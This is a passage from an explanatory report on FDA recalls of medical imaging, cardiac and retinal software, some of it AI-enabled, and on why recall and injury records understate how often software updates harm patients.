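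Individual recalls show what can go wrong when software changes:

- In 2026, Merge Healthcare warned users of its imaging software, which isn't AI, that small preview images from one patient's study could appear while another patient's study was open. The FDA lists the cause as a software design change. Until a corrected version was ready, Merge asked users to switch off the automatic refresh of these previews.
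- In 2021, Caption Health recalled version 1.2.0 of its AI software for estimating how much blood the heart pumps, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021). The software included video frames it shouldn't have, according to *FDA Device Recall #Z-2111-2021*, which gives the number of systems as 15. A test of the model on correctly selected frames would have missed this fault.
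- In 2022, Diagnos recalled version 4.7.2 of its retinal analysis software because some AI features potentially lacked market approval, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022). The stated problem was legal, and a regulatory reviewer who compared the new features with the existing clearance could have caught it before release.

Retraining is not listed as the cause of any of these recalls. Monitoring only the model would probably have missed all three problems, because the faults were in the image display, the choice of frames and the approval.

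Faults in connected services can also last for years. Philips recalled software for monitoring heart patients outside hospital because it hadn't routed some heart recordings properly between July 2022 and July 2024, so health professionals never reviewed them. MedTech Dive reports that the recall affected nearly 41,300 customers. Automatically comparing the number of recordings sent with the number reviewed might have exposed the gap within days.

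### Why the recall record is incomplete

Recalls and injury reports are poor evidence of how often updates harm patients. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that makers hadn't labelled as recalls, so their count would miss a bad model that its maker quietly replaced. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, they found neither a report in the FDA's database of device problems nor a safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched.

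Many recalls also have little to do with diagnostic models. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 29 of 239 products that combined software with hardware, but for only 14 of 664 that were software alone. The lower rate doesn't prove that standalone software is safer, because its errors can be harder to notice than a hardware fault such as overheating. If a radiologist and the software both miss a pneumonia, the radiologist may never learn of the error and so can't report it.

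The rate of recalls per update is also unknown, because no public database counts the updates that makers release. Seven recalls attributed to software changes would be a rate of 7% if makers had released 100 updates, but 0.07% if they had released 10,000.
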